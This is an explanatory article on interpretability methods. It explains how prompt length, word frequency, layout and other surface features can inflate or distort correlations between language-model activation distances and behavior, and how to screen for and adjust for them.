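# Controlling for length, frequency and other surface features when relating activation geometry to model behavior

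## What it means for distances between activations to predict behavior

Activation geometry is the pattern of distances among the internal states, or activations, that a set of inputs produces in a neural network. Interpretability researchers commonly find that inputs whose activations are close together tend to get similar responses from the model. They often take this as evidence that the model uses the geometry, or at least that the geometry reflects something the model uses.

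The two sets of distances can also agree because both depend on surface features, which are properties such as length, word frequency and layout that anyone can identify without understanding the text. For example, long inputs may produce similar activations and also draw similar answers. Controlling for surface features means working out how much of the agreement would remain without their influence.

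### Activations and distance matrices

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly with information from other tokens. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector after that layer's update. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. To compare whole inputs, or items, researchers need one vector per item. They usually take the activation of the last token or an average over several tokens.

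The researcher then computes a distance for every pair of items. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. These distances form a distance matrix, in which row *i*, column *j* is the distance between items *i* and *j*. Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. The matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so only the entries above the diagonal are needed. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 of these for *N* items, or about 12.5 million for 5,000 words.

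Researchers can build a matrix of the same shape from behavior, for example by recording which answers a model chooses. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a cue word and 16 candidate words, and had each model pick the two candidates closest in meaning to the cue. They repeated this 313 times per cue, enough to pair each cue once with every other noun in a 5,000-noun vocabulary. Two cues count as behaviorally similar if the model tends to pick the same words for both.

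The other way uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which carry more detail than a single choice. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared two such distributions with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the Fisher–Rao distance instead.

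Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is the last step. It lines up the upper triangles of the two matrices and correlates them:

$$r_{\text{RSA}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(\{D^{\text{act}}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^{\text{beh}}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that distances between activations and distances in behavior have a perfect increasing relationship, which is linear if the correlation is Pearson's and in rank order if it is Spearman's. A score of 0 means that they have no linear (or rank-order) relationship. Real scores are usually well below 1. Averaging over models, layers and ways of extracting the activations, Schiekiera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 for the forced-choice task, or about 18% shared variance. When the models instead produced five free associations to each cue, the correlation was 0.18.

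### Four prompts and a score near 1

Suppose a researcher gives a model four messages, two about cooking and two about tax. For each message, the researcher asks the model whether the writer is an expert and records the probability it gives to "yes". To keep the arithmetic short, assume each activation has only two numbers.

| Message | Topic | Tokens | Activation | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
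| A | cooking | 10 | (3, 4) | 0.12 |
| B | tax | 20 | (6, 8) | 0.20 |
| C | cooking | 40 | (12, 16) | 0.38 |
| D | tax | 80 | (24, 32) | 0.70 |

Message length determines every value in this table. Each activation is the vector (3, 4) multiplied by a tenth of the token count, and the probability of "yes" rises with the token count. Neither depends on what the message is about or how well its writer knows the subject.

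The activations of A and B differ by (3, 4), so their Euclidean distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Their behavioral distance is the difference between their probabilities of "yes", which is 0.08. The same calculations give both distances for each of the other five pairs.

| Pair | Difference in tokens | Activation distance | Behavior distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10 | 5 | 0.08 |
| A–C | 30 | 15 | 0.26 |
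| A–D | 70 | 35 | 0.58 |
| B–C | 20 | 10 | 0.18 |
| B–D | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| C–D | 40 | 20 | 0.32 |

The activation distances average 19.17 and the behavior distances 0.32. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 11.00. The squared deviations sum to 670.8 for the activations and 0.1808 for behavior. Pearson's correlation is therefore 11.00/√(670.8 × 0.1808), or 0.999. Spearman's is exactly 1, because the two columns rank the pairs identically.

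The distances reflect message length, but someone who saw only the score might report that the model has an internal map of expertise and consults it when judging writers. Messages on the same topic are even farther apart on average (22.5) than messages on different topics (17.5). The small sample isn't the problem, because the score would stay close to 1 with a thousand more messages built by the same rule.

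Real models encode length in their activations. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports hidden units that encode length in models writing summaries, and scaling those units changed the length of the summaries. Labels can also correlate with length. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, a classifier given only prompt length could partly tell which prompts described a specious methodology. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 81% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The prompt templates had unequal lengths in some subject domains, so length was useless in one domain (0.49) and nearly sufficient in another (0.94). A classifier trained on the model's activations stayed well above chance after the researchers removed the direction associated with length, so length explained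 only part of its performance.

### From brain scans to language models

RSA comes from neuroscience. A brain scan records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, a computational model has artificial units, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which volume. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed computing a distance matrix for each system over the same stimuli, then comparing the matrices instead of the raw measurements, which are not directly comparable. The paper demonstrated the method by comparing brain responses to pictures of objects with models of widely varying complexity. Laakso and Cottrell had used the same idea in 2000 to compare neural networks with different numbers of units.

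Representational similarity analysis was meant to include behavior from the start. Kriegeskorte's page at MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists explicit dissimilarity judgments, confusion frequencies and reaction times as data for a behavioral matrix. The software released with *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) supports comparisons between brain and behavioral data.

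Language researchers then adopted the method. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) used it to compare language models, including ELMo and BERT, with each other and with brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They also compared each model with itself while varying how many preceding sentences it received. Adding context always changed BERT's geometry, however much context the model already had. This shows directly that the amount of text, apart from the word under study, can change the distances RSA uses. On comparisons between models and brains, they wrote, "Merely demonstrating a correlation between two black boxes is clearly not sufficient."

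In a language model, unlike in a brain, both the internal state and the behavior are fully observable. Researchers now regularly make claims that link the two. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports strong correlations between activation distances and output distances for concepts such as weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, provided that distance is measured along the curve on which the activations lie.

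*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) makes a related claim about whole models. Across 17 models, those whose internal representations changed at greater depth under different system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) also produced more varied outputs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.761. The paper measured variety by word overlap between outputs, which changes mechanically when a prompt dictates a format. Without the format prompts, the correlation was 0.645. Removing them was a sensible check, but it covers only layout, and answer length would also affect word overlap.

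### Why a high score does not identify its cause

RSA is general because it discards information. It compares similarities among activations with similarities among behaviors, rather than comparing activations with behaviors directly. Before computing the correlation, the researcher reduces each pair of items to two numbers, one for how similar their activations are and one for how similar the behaviors are. Neither number shows which property of the items made them near or far.

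Philosophers raised this difficulty before RSA had its name. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, arguing against Paul Churchland in the 1990s, imagined two people who give dogs matching positions but have different concepts of a dog. One places dogs at "small" on a scale of size and "medium" on a scale of speed, while the other places them at "small" on usefulness and "medium" on furriness.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in four settings that produced high RSA scores between systems that respond to different properties of the stimuli. They called this the "mimic effect".

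The simplest example has two systems and 100 points on a plane, in two clusters. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other it depends only on the angle between them at the origin. With clusters centered at (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart in both distance and angle, and the systems' matrices correlate highly. With clusters centered at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation is low. The score changes even though the systems stay the same, and Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect".

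The next experiment used VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. They trained one copy of the network normally and computed the matrix of distances between its ten categories. They then added a single pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. A search program chose the ten positions so that the distances between pixels correlated above 0.90 with the distances between categories in the normal network. A second copy, trained on the altered photographs, relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it. The normal network did not use the pixel. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks approached the ceiling, which is the score between two normally trained networks. The scores were much lower when the distances between pixels were uncorrelated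 or negatively correlated with the category distances, and on photographs without pixels they were low in every condition.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects, using 3,200 images and a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. A network that recognized only the position of the patch matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on natural images did. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives the comparison as t(23) = 0.89, p = .384. Finding no significant difference does not prove that the two networks matched the data equally well, but a network that recognized only the patch's position would not be expected to come close.

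The fourth experiment partly answers the objection that natural confounds are not placed by a search program. With human inferior temporal cortex as the target, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand without consulting the brain data. They followed only the obvious hierarchy of the categories, putting pixels for animate things near one another and pixels for faces nearer still. The resulting network again matched the brain data about as well as the normal one (t(28) = 0.46, p = .647), while random positions scored significantly lower. Any property that sorts stimuli into roughly the same hierarchy, such as color or texture, could have the same effect as the pixel.

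None of this proves that a particular published result is an artifact, and Dujmović and colleagues say the same about the existing literature. But in a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue that current and past image datasets probably contain such confounds.

For language models and length, I would put the risk higher still, were it not that length is so easy to measure.

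The pixels had to be placed carefully so that their distances imitated distances between categories, but length is a single number per item, so any steady influence of length on both activations and behavior automatically produces matching distances, as in the four-prompt example. Word frequency works the same way, and there are signs of it in real data. Schiekiera and colleagues found that their forced-choice score rose from 0.37 for the rarest third of their nouns to 0.47 for the most common third, even after they reweighted the answers to reduce the influence of frequent words. This shows that the score depends on which words are in the set, though not that frequency created the score.

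RSA can also understate how similar two systems are. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have symmetries, functionally equivalent networks can have quite different similarity matrices, and ordinary training can make a network's matrix drift over time. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two systems work differently.

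### What is a correlation of 0.40 worth?

In most real cases, length explains some of the relationship between activation distances and behavior, but not all of it as in the four-prompt example. Suppose a researcher computes three distance matrices for a set of prompts, one from activations, one from behavior and one from length. Each entry in the length matrix is the difference in token count between two prompts. The correlations among the three matrices are as follows.

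| Matrices compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activation and behavior | 0.40 |
| Activation and length | 0.60 |
| Behavior and length | 0.50 |

On its own, the correlation of 0.40 between activation distances and behavior would look respectable beside the published scores above. But length distances correlate more strongly with both activation distances and behavior than those two do with each other, so length may account for some of the 0.40. A partial correlation relates two quantities while holding a third constant. Here it can be calculated from the three correlations, and it shows how much of the relationship would remain after a linear adjustment for length. Whether that adjustment is appropriate depends on whether length is a confound or a step in the process by which the model arrives at its answer.

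Researchers can control for a surface feature such as length in three ways. When designing the study, they can choose or write items so that length does not vary with the property under study. With statistical adjustment, they can keep the items as they are and estimate the relation between activations and behavior that remains after accounting for length. They can also intervene on the activations, leaving the prompt and its length unchanged, and check whether the behavior changes as the geometry predicts.

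## Finding the surface features that could explain the result

A surface feature can make activation distances agree with behavior only if it is related to both, so a researcher needs a plausible explanation of how each candidate relates to the activations and to the behavior. Eight features are worth checking in almost any study of a language model.

| Feature | Route to the activations | Route to behavior |
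|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | The last token draws on more text, and an average covers more vectors | Accuracy often falls as prompts grow |
| Output length | Activations carry information about how long the answer will be | Length changes word overlap and summed probabilities |
| Position | The model encodes where each token stands | Models retrieve facts more easily from some parts of a prompt |
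| Word frequency | Common words shape the network more during training | Models recall common facts better |
| Tokens per word | The last piece of a split word starts from a different vector than a whole word | The model must get several tokens right in a row |
| Layout | Line breaks, list marks and scripts are tokens too | The format of a prompt often carries over to the answer |
| Shared words | Prompts with the same words start from the same vectors | Models reuse words from the prompt |
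| Token read out | An activation reflects its own token as well as the text before it | Some tokens signal what comes next |

Output length can be partly predicted from a model's activations before the model has written anything. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) did this at the last token of the prompt with linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length. Two prompts can therefore have similar activations partly because they lead to answers of similar length. The hidden units studied in *Length Representations in Large Language Models* also became more active as prompts grew more specific about the desired length.

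In another experiment, Merzouk and colleagues tracked the estimated remaining length while Qwen3-4B solved problems. At the 55 places where the model wrote "Wait", the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparison positions it fell by 0.7. The model's state may have changed because more work was coming, but the comparison positions held other words, so a probe that only gave weight to the word "Wait" would also produce the jump, as they acknowledge. Any study that reads activations at the last token has this problem if its prompts end in different tokens.

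Layout can affect accuracy even when length does not change. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) padded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% correctly without padding, 57.5% with neutral text padding and 36.0% with whitespace padding. Controlling for token count would not distinguish the two padded conditions, because they have the same length.

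### Measuring the features

Researchers should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model they study, rather than assume that character or word counts are a substitute. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that the choice matters. They tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from seven letters. The models found long words less often than short ones. Long words also tend to have more tokens, so either letter count or token count could be responsible. The two counts correlated at only 0.466 across the 2,007 target words, low enough that their effects could be separated.

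| Models | Predictor of success | Held constant | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 configurations | Characters | Tokens | −0.446 |
| All 39 configurations | Tokens | Characters | −0.110 |
| 30 Qwen3 configurations | Characters | Tokens | −0.399 |
| 30 Qwen3 configurations | Tokens | Characters | −0.004 |

For the Qwen3 models, token count does not help predict success once character length is in the analysis. But these figures imply a raw correlation of about −0.21 between token count and success, so a researcher who had counted only tokens could easily have blamed the tokenizer. The −0.110 for all configurations is harder to interpret, because Tuck and Verma used Qwen3's tokenizer for every word, including those that Claude and GPT-5-mini had to find. They also compared words of equal length, which can reveal an effect in part of the range that an overall figure near zero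 hides. More tokens went with less success among five-letter words (−0.139) and six-letter words (−0.213), but there was no significant effect among four-letter or seven-letter words.

The best source for word frequency is the text the model was trained on. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted terms with two tools. What's in My Big Data? (WIMBD) is a searchable index of several open training sets. Batch Search, which they built themselves, counts terms in the exact token sequences a model was trained on. It searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in about a day on 900 processors. The two tools gave very similar counts.

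Most developers do not release their training data, so researchers usually use published word counts instead. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of what language models encode about words, uses counts from speech, books, news, blogs, Twitter and film subtitles. Researchers can check whether their result depends on which list they choose. Merullo and colleagues showed that researchers can also use a model's own representations to predict roughly how often a term appeared in training. That estimate would be a poor control because adjusting for it would partly adjust the activations for themselves.

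RSA requires a distance matrix for each feature, like the earlier matrix of differences in token count. Taking logarithms of the counts first makes the difference between 10 and 20 tokens equal to the difference between 1,000 and 2,000. Logarithms are often more sensible for frequency too. The layout distance can be 0 for two prompts with the same format and 1 otherwise, and the shared-word distance can be the fraction of their distinct tokens that appear in only one of them.

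A matrix of differences can still miss part of a feature's influence. A pair of equally short prompts and a pair of equally long prompts both have a length difference of zero. But if a researcher averages activations over tokens, the long prompts may lie closer together because word-specific variation cancels out in a longer average. Adding a second matrix with each pair's average length would capture this effect.

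### Screening each feature against both sides

The first screen correlates each feature matrix with the activation matrix and with the behavior matrix. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 German nouns in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*. Their behavior matrix came from people who saw three words at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers compared it with matrices from five older language models, then correlated the model matrices with matrices for word frequency, word length and spelling similarity.

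| Model | Human judgments | Word frequency | Word length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

A single feature can linearly account for a whole correlation between activations and behavior only if its correlation with the activations times its correlation with behavior equals that correlation. Neither factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the correlation being explained. For BERT large, frequency correlates with the model at 0.19, which is too weak to produce the 0.37 correlation between the model and people's judgments, however strongly those judgments follow frequency. No surface feature in the table meets this requirement for any of the five models. Several features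 together still might explain the correlation, and so might one feature that has a nonlinear effect or was measured poorly. The correlations with length are low partly because Iaia and colleagues matched many of their words for length.

In the earlier example with three matrices, by contrast, length's correlations with activations and with behavior multiply to 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so length could account for three quarters of the 0.40 correlation between activations and behavior.

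In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) found that models failed more often on longer problems, even when every prompt fit easily into the context window. They gave five models 607 new mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. The failure rate correlated at 0.28 with problem length and at 0.32 with the length of the reference solution, which the models never saw. In a regression that allowed each model its own failure rate and sensitivity to length, doubling the problem's length was associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher. They measured length in words, not tokens, and present the associations as descriptive, not causal. A correlation of 0.28 is still large enough to matter if activations also vary with prompt length.

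How closely activations follow length depends partly on how the researcher extracts them. Liu and Neubig measured how well they could predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022). For BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, this score correlated with phrase length at 0.71 to 0.79 when they averaged over all tokens, but only at −0.07 to 0.17 when they used the special token at the start of the input. Correlations with frequency, measured on a smaller set of phrases, were weaker, and the strongest reliable one was −0.22. These models are too old for their correlations to serve as estimates for current models.

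The second screen is a feature-only baseline, which predicts behavior from the surface feature alone. If it predicts as well as the activations do, the surface feature is enough to explain their success. In the three-matrix example, length alone scores 0.50 against behavior, while the activations score 0.40. The length-only classifier in the study of how models judge sources was such a baseline.

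Merzouk and colleagues built several baselines for their probe of answer length. The simplest always guesses the median length. The others predict length from surface features of the prompt using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The word features are TF-IDF scores, which count the words in a prompt and give more weight to words that few prompts contain.

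| Predictor of answer length (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K) | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length | 58.7 |
| Prompt length features only | 52.4 |
| Word features only | 52.0 |
| All surface features | 50.5 |
| Probe on the activations | 42.3 |

The probe improved on the median by 16.4 tokens, but the surface features alone improved on it by 8.2. The sensible baseline for the probe is therefore the surface features' 50.5, not the median's 58.7. The probe's remaining 8.2-token advantage shows only that the activations contain something useful that a linear model of these particular features does not capture.

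For distances, a baseline can also consist of pairs that share only surface properties. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measures the overlap between the internal features that two texts activate. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many components, few of which are active at once. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so comparing the same Serbian sentence in both scripts isolates script, while comparing Serbian and Russian sentences with the same content, both in Cyrillic, isolates language. The baseline is the overlap when a text is paired with a randomly chosen partner that has the same surface properties. Without it, a high overlap between the Serbian and Russian sentences could come from the shared alphabet alone.

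### When the average lengths barely differ

Authors often dismiss length as an explanation by reporting that it hardly differs between conditions. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) compares phrases that become more specific, such as "report", "audit report" and "environmental audit report", with control phrases that add ordinary description, such as "written dated report". The more specific phrases moved farther from their starting point in activation space, and their different wordings formed tighter clusters. The average sentence lengths, in each model's own tokens, were as follows.

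| Model | Refinement, first to last level | Control, first to last level |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 10.5 to 11.1 | 11.5 to 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 to 11.8 | 12.3 to 12.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.4 to 10.8 | 11.3 to 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.4 to 11.6 | 12.3 to 12.5 |

Godoy Ortiz concludes that length cannot account for the geometry. This is fairly convincing for the movement. Average length grew by at most 0.6 tokens, and by almost the same amount in both conditions, so it is unlikely to explain why one condition moved farther. However, the control sentences were about one token longer throughout, which is 8 to 10% of the length of such short sentences.

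Average length can't show whether length explains the tighter clusters, because a cluster's size depends on how much its 16 sentences differ from one another. Four sentences of 11 tokens each have the same average length as four of 7, 9, 13 and 15. If activations encode length, the second group's activations will be more spread out even if the meanings vary equally. Ruling out length would require measuring how much it varies within each group, or comparing groups in which it varies equally.

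The number of items can have a similar effect. When Godoy Ortiz removed the 8% of sentences that had awkward endings or explicit cues, the share of layers showing tighter clusters under refinement fell from 98% to 66%. The fall was an artifact of the measure of cluster size, which adds up more terms when a group has more sentences. With every group cut to 12 sentences, the share was 97%.

### Which features should a researcher hold constant?

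Whether to adjust for a feature that passes both screens depends on what causes what, which we can't determine from the correlations alone. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

| Role of the feature | Diagram | Result of holding it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Confound | activations ← feature → behavior | Removes a false association |
| Mediator | activations → feature → behavior | Removes part of a real effect |
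| Collider | activations → feature ← behavior | Creates a false association |

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Holding it constant makes its causes look related even when they are not, and so does choosing items by their value on it. Suppose a set of 400 math problems has 100 each that are short and easy, short and hard, long and easy, and long and hard. Length and difficulty are unrelated in this set. Models fail every problem that is long or hard and solve the rest. If we keep only the problems that models fail, we lose the short, easy ones. Every remaining short problem is then hard, but only half of the long ones are, so the correlation between length and difficulty becomes −0.5.

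Cabrera and colleagues selected their problems in a similar way, rejecting or revising those that did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5.2 Thinking fail. A short problem had to be hard in some other way to get into the set. This probably weakened the association between length and failure, so the correlation of 0.28 may be lower than it would be for mathematics problems in general. Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly.

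In many cases, time order rules out one direction of causation between a surface feature and the activations. The activations cannot have caused the prompt's length, which is fixed before the model processes the prompt, and an answer's length cannot have caused the prompt's activations because the answer comes after them.

#### Prompt length that the experimenter sets

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the information a model needed and the question. When MMLU problems were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still recite the relevant text exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. The researchers set the prompt length themselves, so it cannot have resulted from question difficulty. In a study relating activation distances to behavior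 on such prompts, length would be a confound, and holding it constant would be right, unless the claim is that long prompts lower accuracy by changing the geometry. In that case, length is the cause under study and the activations are the mediator.

Even here, token count may be the wrong variable. Longer prompts have more content as well as more tokens, and Liu separated the two. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the code. Liu kept the length and the position of the statement fixed and changed only the surrounding text. When that text was neutral, Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When it consisted of statements of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more.

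Most of the damage came from rival statements that gave a different code for the same word. Prompts of 512 tokens contained 0.8 of these rivals on average and prompts of 32,768 tokens contained 50.5, so length was partly a proxy for the number of rivals. Across five models and prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of length explained only 2 to 8% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while a measure of the model's attention to the correct statement explained 35 to 58%.

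The attention measure is probably a mediator, meaning that rivals reduce attention to the correct statement and this reduction causes errors. Once attention was in the analysis, the number of rivals explained at most another 4% of the variation. A researcher who controlled for attention when testing whether rivals matter would wrongly conclude that they hardly do. Liu measured attention but didn't manipulate it, so this causal order is likely but not proven.

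Du and colleagues tried to isolate length by hiding the filler from the model's attention while keeping every token's position, and accuracy still fell. Liu found the same on MMLU. But in the retrieval task, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Hiding the filler changes more than length, because it leaves a long gap in the positions, and such gaps do not occur in training. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and the cause of the larger losses there is still unknown.

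#### Output length that follows from difficulty

Hard problems tend to produce long answers and also wrong ones. Suppose a researcher finds that activations at the end of the prompt predict errors, and a reviewer asks for a control for answer length. Difficulty is the common cause in this case:

$$\text{answer length} \leftarrow \text{difficulty} \rightarrow \text{errors}$$

The activations also affect answer length. When Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its answers to GSM8K problems became longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. Answer length therefore depends on both the activations and the difficulty of the problem. If long reasoning helps the model find errors, length is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the activations' effect. Length is also a collider, because among answers of equal length, the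 activations and the difficulty can become related in ways they otherwise are not.

A better control would measure difficulty before the model answers. It could use the failure rates of other models or the length of a reference solution, though Cabrera and colleagues point out that this length also depends on who wrote the solution and which method they chose. If the behavior score changes with length, as word overlap does, switching to a different score is cleaner than adjusting for length.

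#### Word frequency, which also affects what a model learns

Merullo and colleagues studied facts such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind of fact, they tested whether one linear rule could turn the model's vector for the subject into its vector for the answer, and whether using that rule to edit the subject's vector changed the model's answer as intended. Success on the second test correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. Controlling only for single-word frequency would therefore miss part of the association. The quality of the linear rule also correlated strongly with how accurately the model recalled the facts.

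Frequency is thus related to both geometry and behavior, as a confound would be. But a model also learns more about things it encounters often, and that knowledge could shape both its activations and its answers:

$$\text{frequency} \rightarrow \text{knowledge}, \qquad \text{activations} \leftarrow \text{knowledge} \rightarrow \text{behavior}$$

Suppose a measure of the model's knowledge has a variance of 1, and frequency explains 64% of that variance. Suppose also that a score from the activations and a score from behavior each equal this measure plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The two scores then correlate at 0.50. Holding frequency constant leaves 0.36 of the variance in knowledge, so the correlation drops to 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. The correlation nearly halves even though frequency affects both scores only through what the model learned.

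The same drop could occur if common words had distinctive vectors and the model favored them in its answers. The drop doesn't show which explanation is right, so the right adjustment depends on the claim. Claiming that the geometry reflects more than frequency requires holding frequency constant. If the claim is that the geometry reflects what the model has learned, the adjusted score is probably too low and the unadjusted score may be too high, so a careful author would report both.

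### Answer length, correctness and confidence

Even with the same three variables, the question being tested depends on which one is held constant. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) propose detecting wrong answers from the model's confidence in the first meaningful token of its answer. Confidence is high when one token has most of the probability and low when many tokens share it. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so Gabriel and Wang checked whether the score merely tracks length. They correlated confidence with length on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, then repeated the calculation with correctness held constant.

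| Questions | Model | Confidence and length | With correctness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

On PopQA the association nearly vanishes, and Gabriel and Wang attribute it largely to correctness. On TriviaQA much of it remains for two of the models, and they list this as a limitation. These figures show whether longer answers start with less confidence when correctness is held fixed.

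Someone who wants to detect errors also needs to know whether confidence still separates right from wrong among answers of the same length. That requires correlating confidence with correctness while holding length constant. Suppose confidence correlates with correctness at 0.60 and with length at −0.16, while length correlates with correctness at −0.25. Holding correctness constant shrinks the correlation between confidence and length to −0.01, while holding length constant only lowers the correlation between confidence and correctness to 0.59.

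The remaining correlation of −0.18 on TriviaQA is therefore less of a problem for the detector than it may appear. Length and confidence never correlate more strongly than −0.25 in these data, so length could contribute at most 0.25 to any correlation between confidence and correctness, and only if it predicted correctness perfectly.

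## Choosing the activations, the distance and the behavioral score

The four messages about cooking and tax scored 0.999 with Euclidean distances because length determined both their activations and the model's answers. Cosine distances between the same activations give no score because they are all zero. Every activation in the example is a multiple of (3, 4), and all four point in the same direction.

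Many researchers mean-center activations before computing cosine distances, which means they subtract the average activation from each item's activation. The average in the example is (11.25, 15). After the subtraction, the shorter messages A and B become (−8.25, −11) and (−5.25, −7), while C and D become (0.75, 1) and (12.75, 17). A and B now point in the opposite direction from C and D, so the cosine distances depend on length again.

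| Distance | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 15 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.999 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Cosine after mean-centering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.49 |

The activations and the answers are the same in every row, and only the measurement differs.

### What Euclidean distance includes and cosine distance leaves out

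The norm of a vector is its distance from the origin. For two activations *x* and *y* with an angle θ between them, the Euclidean distance depends on both norms and on the angle:

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\|x\|\|y\|\cos\theta$$

Rearranging the right-hand side separates the two influences:

$$\|x-y\|^2=(\|x\|-\|y\|)^2+2\|x\|\|y\|(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term is the squared difference in norm. The second is the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, scaled by the norms. In the four-message example the second term is zero, so the Euclidean distances equal the differences in norm. If a researcher rescales every activation to a norm of 1, the first term is zero and the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. The two distances then rank all pairs identically and give the same Spearman score.

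Any surface feature that changes the norm of an activation can therefore affect Euclidean distances without affecting cosine distances. Word frequency may be one such feature. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which the embeddings of frequent tokens, the vectors a model starts from, had smaller norms than those of rare tokens. In OLMo-1B, however, the norms of the vectors used to score possible next tokens rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026). Both results concern fixed vectors for single tokens, so a researcher using middle-layer activations should plot norm against frequency for that layer.

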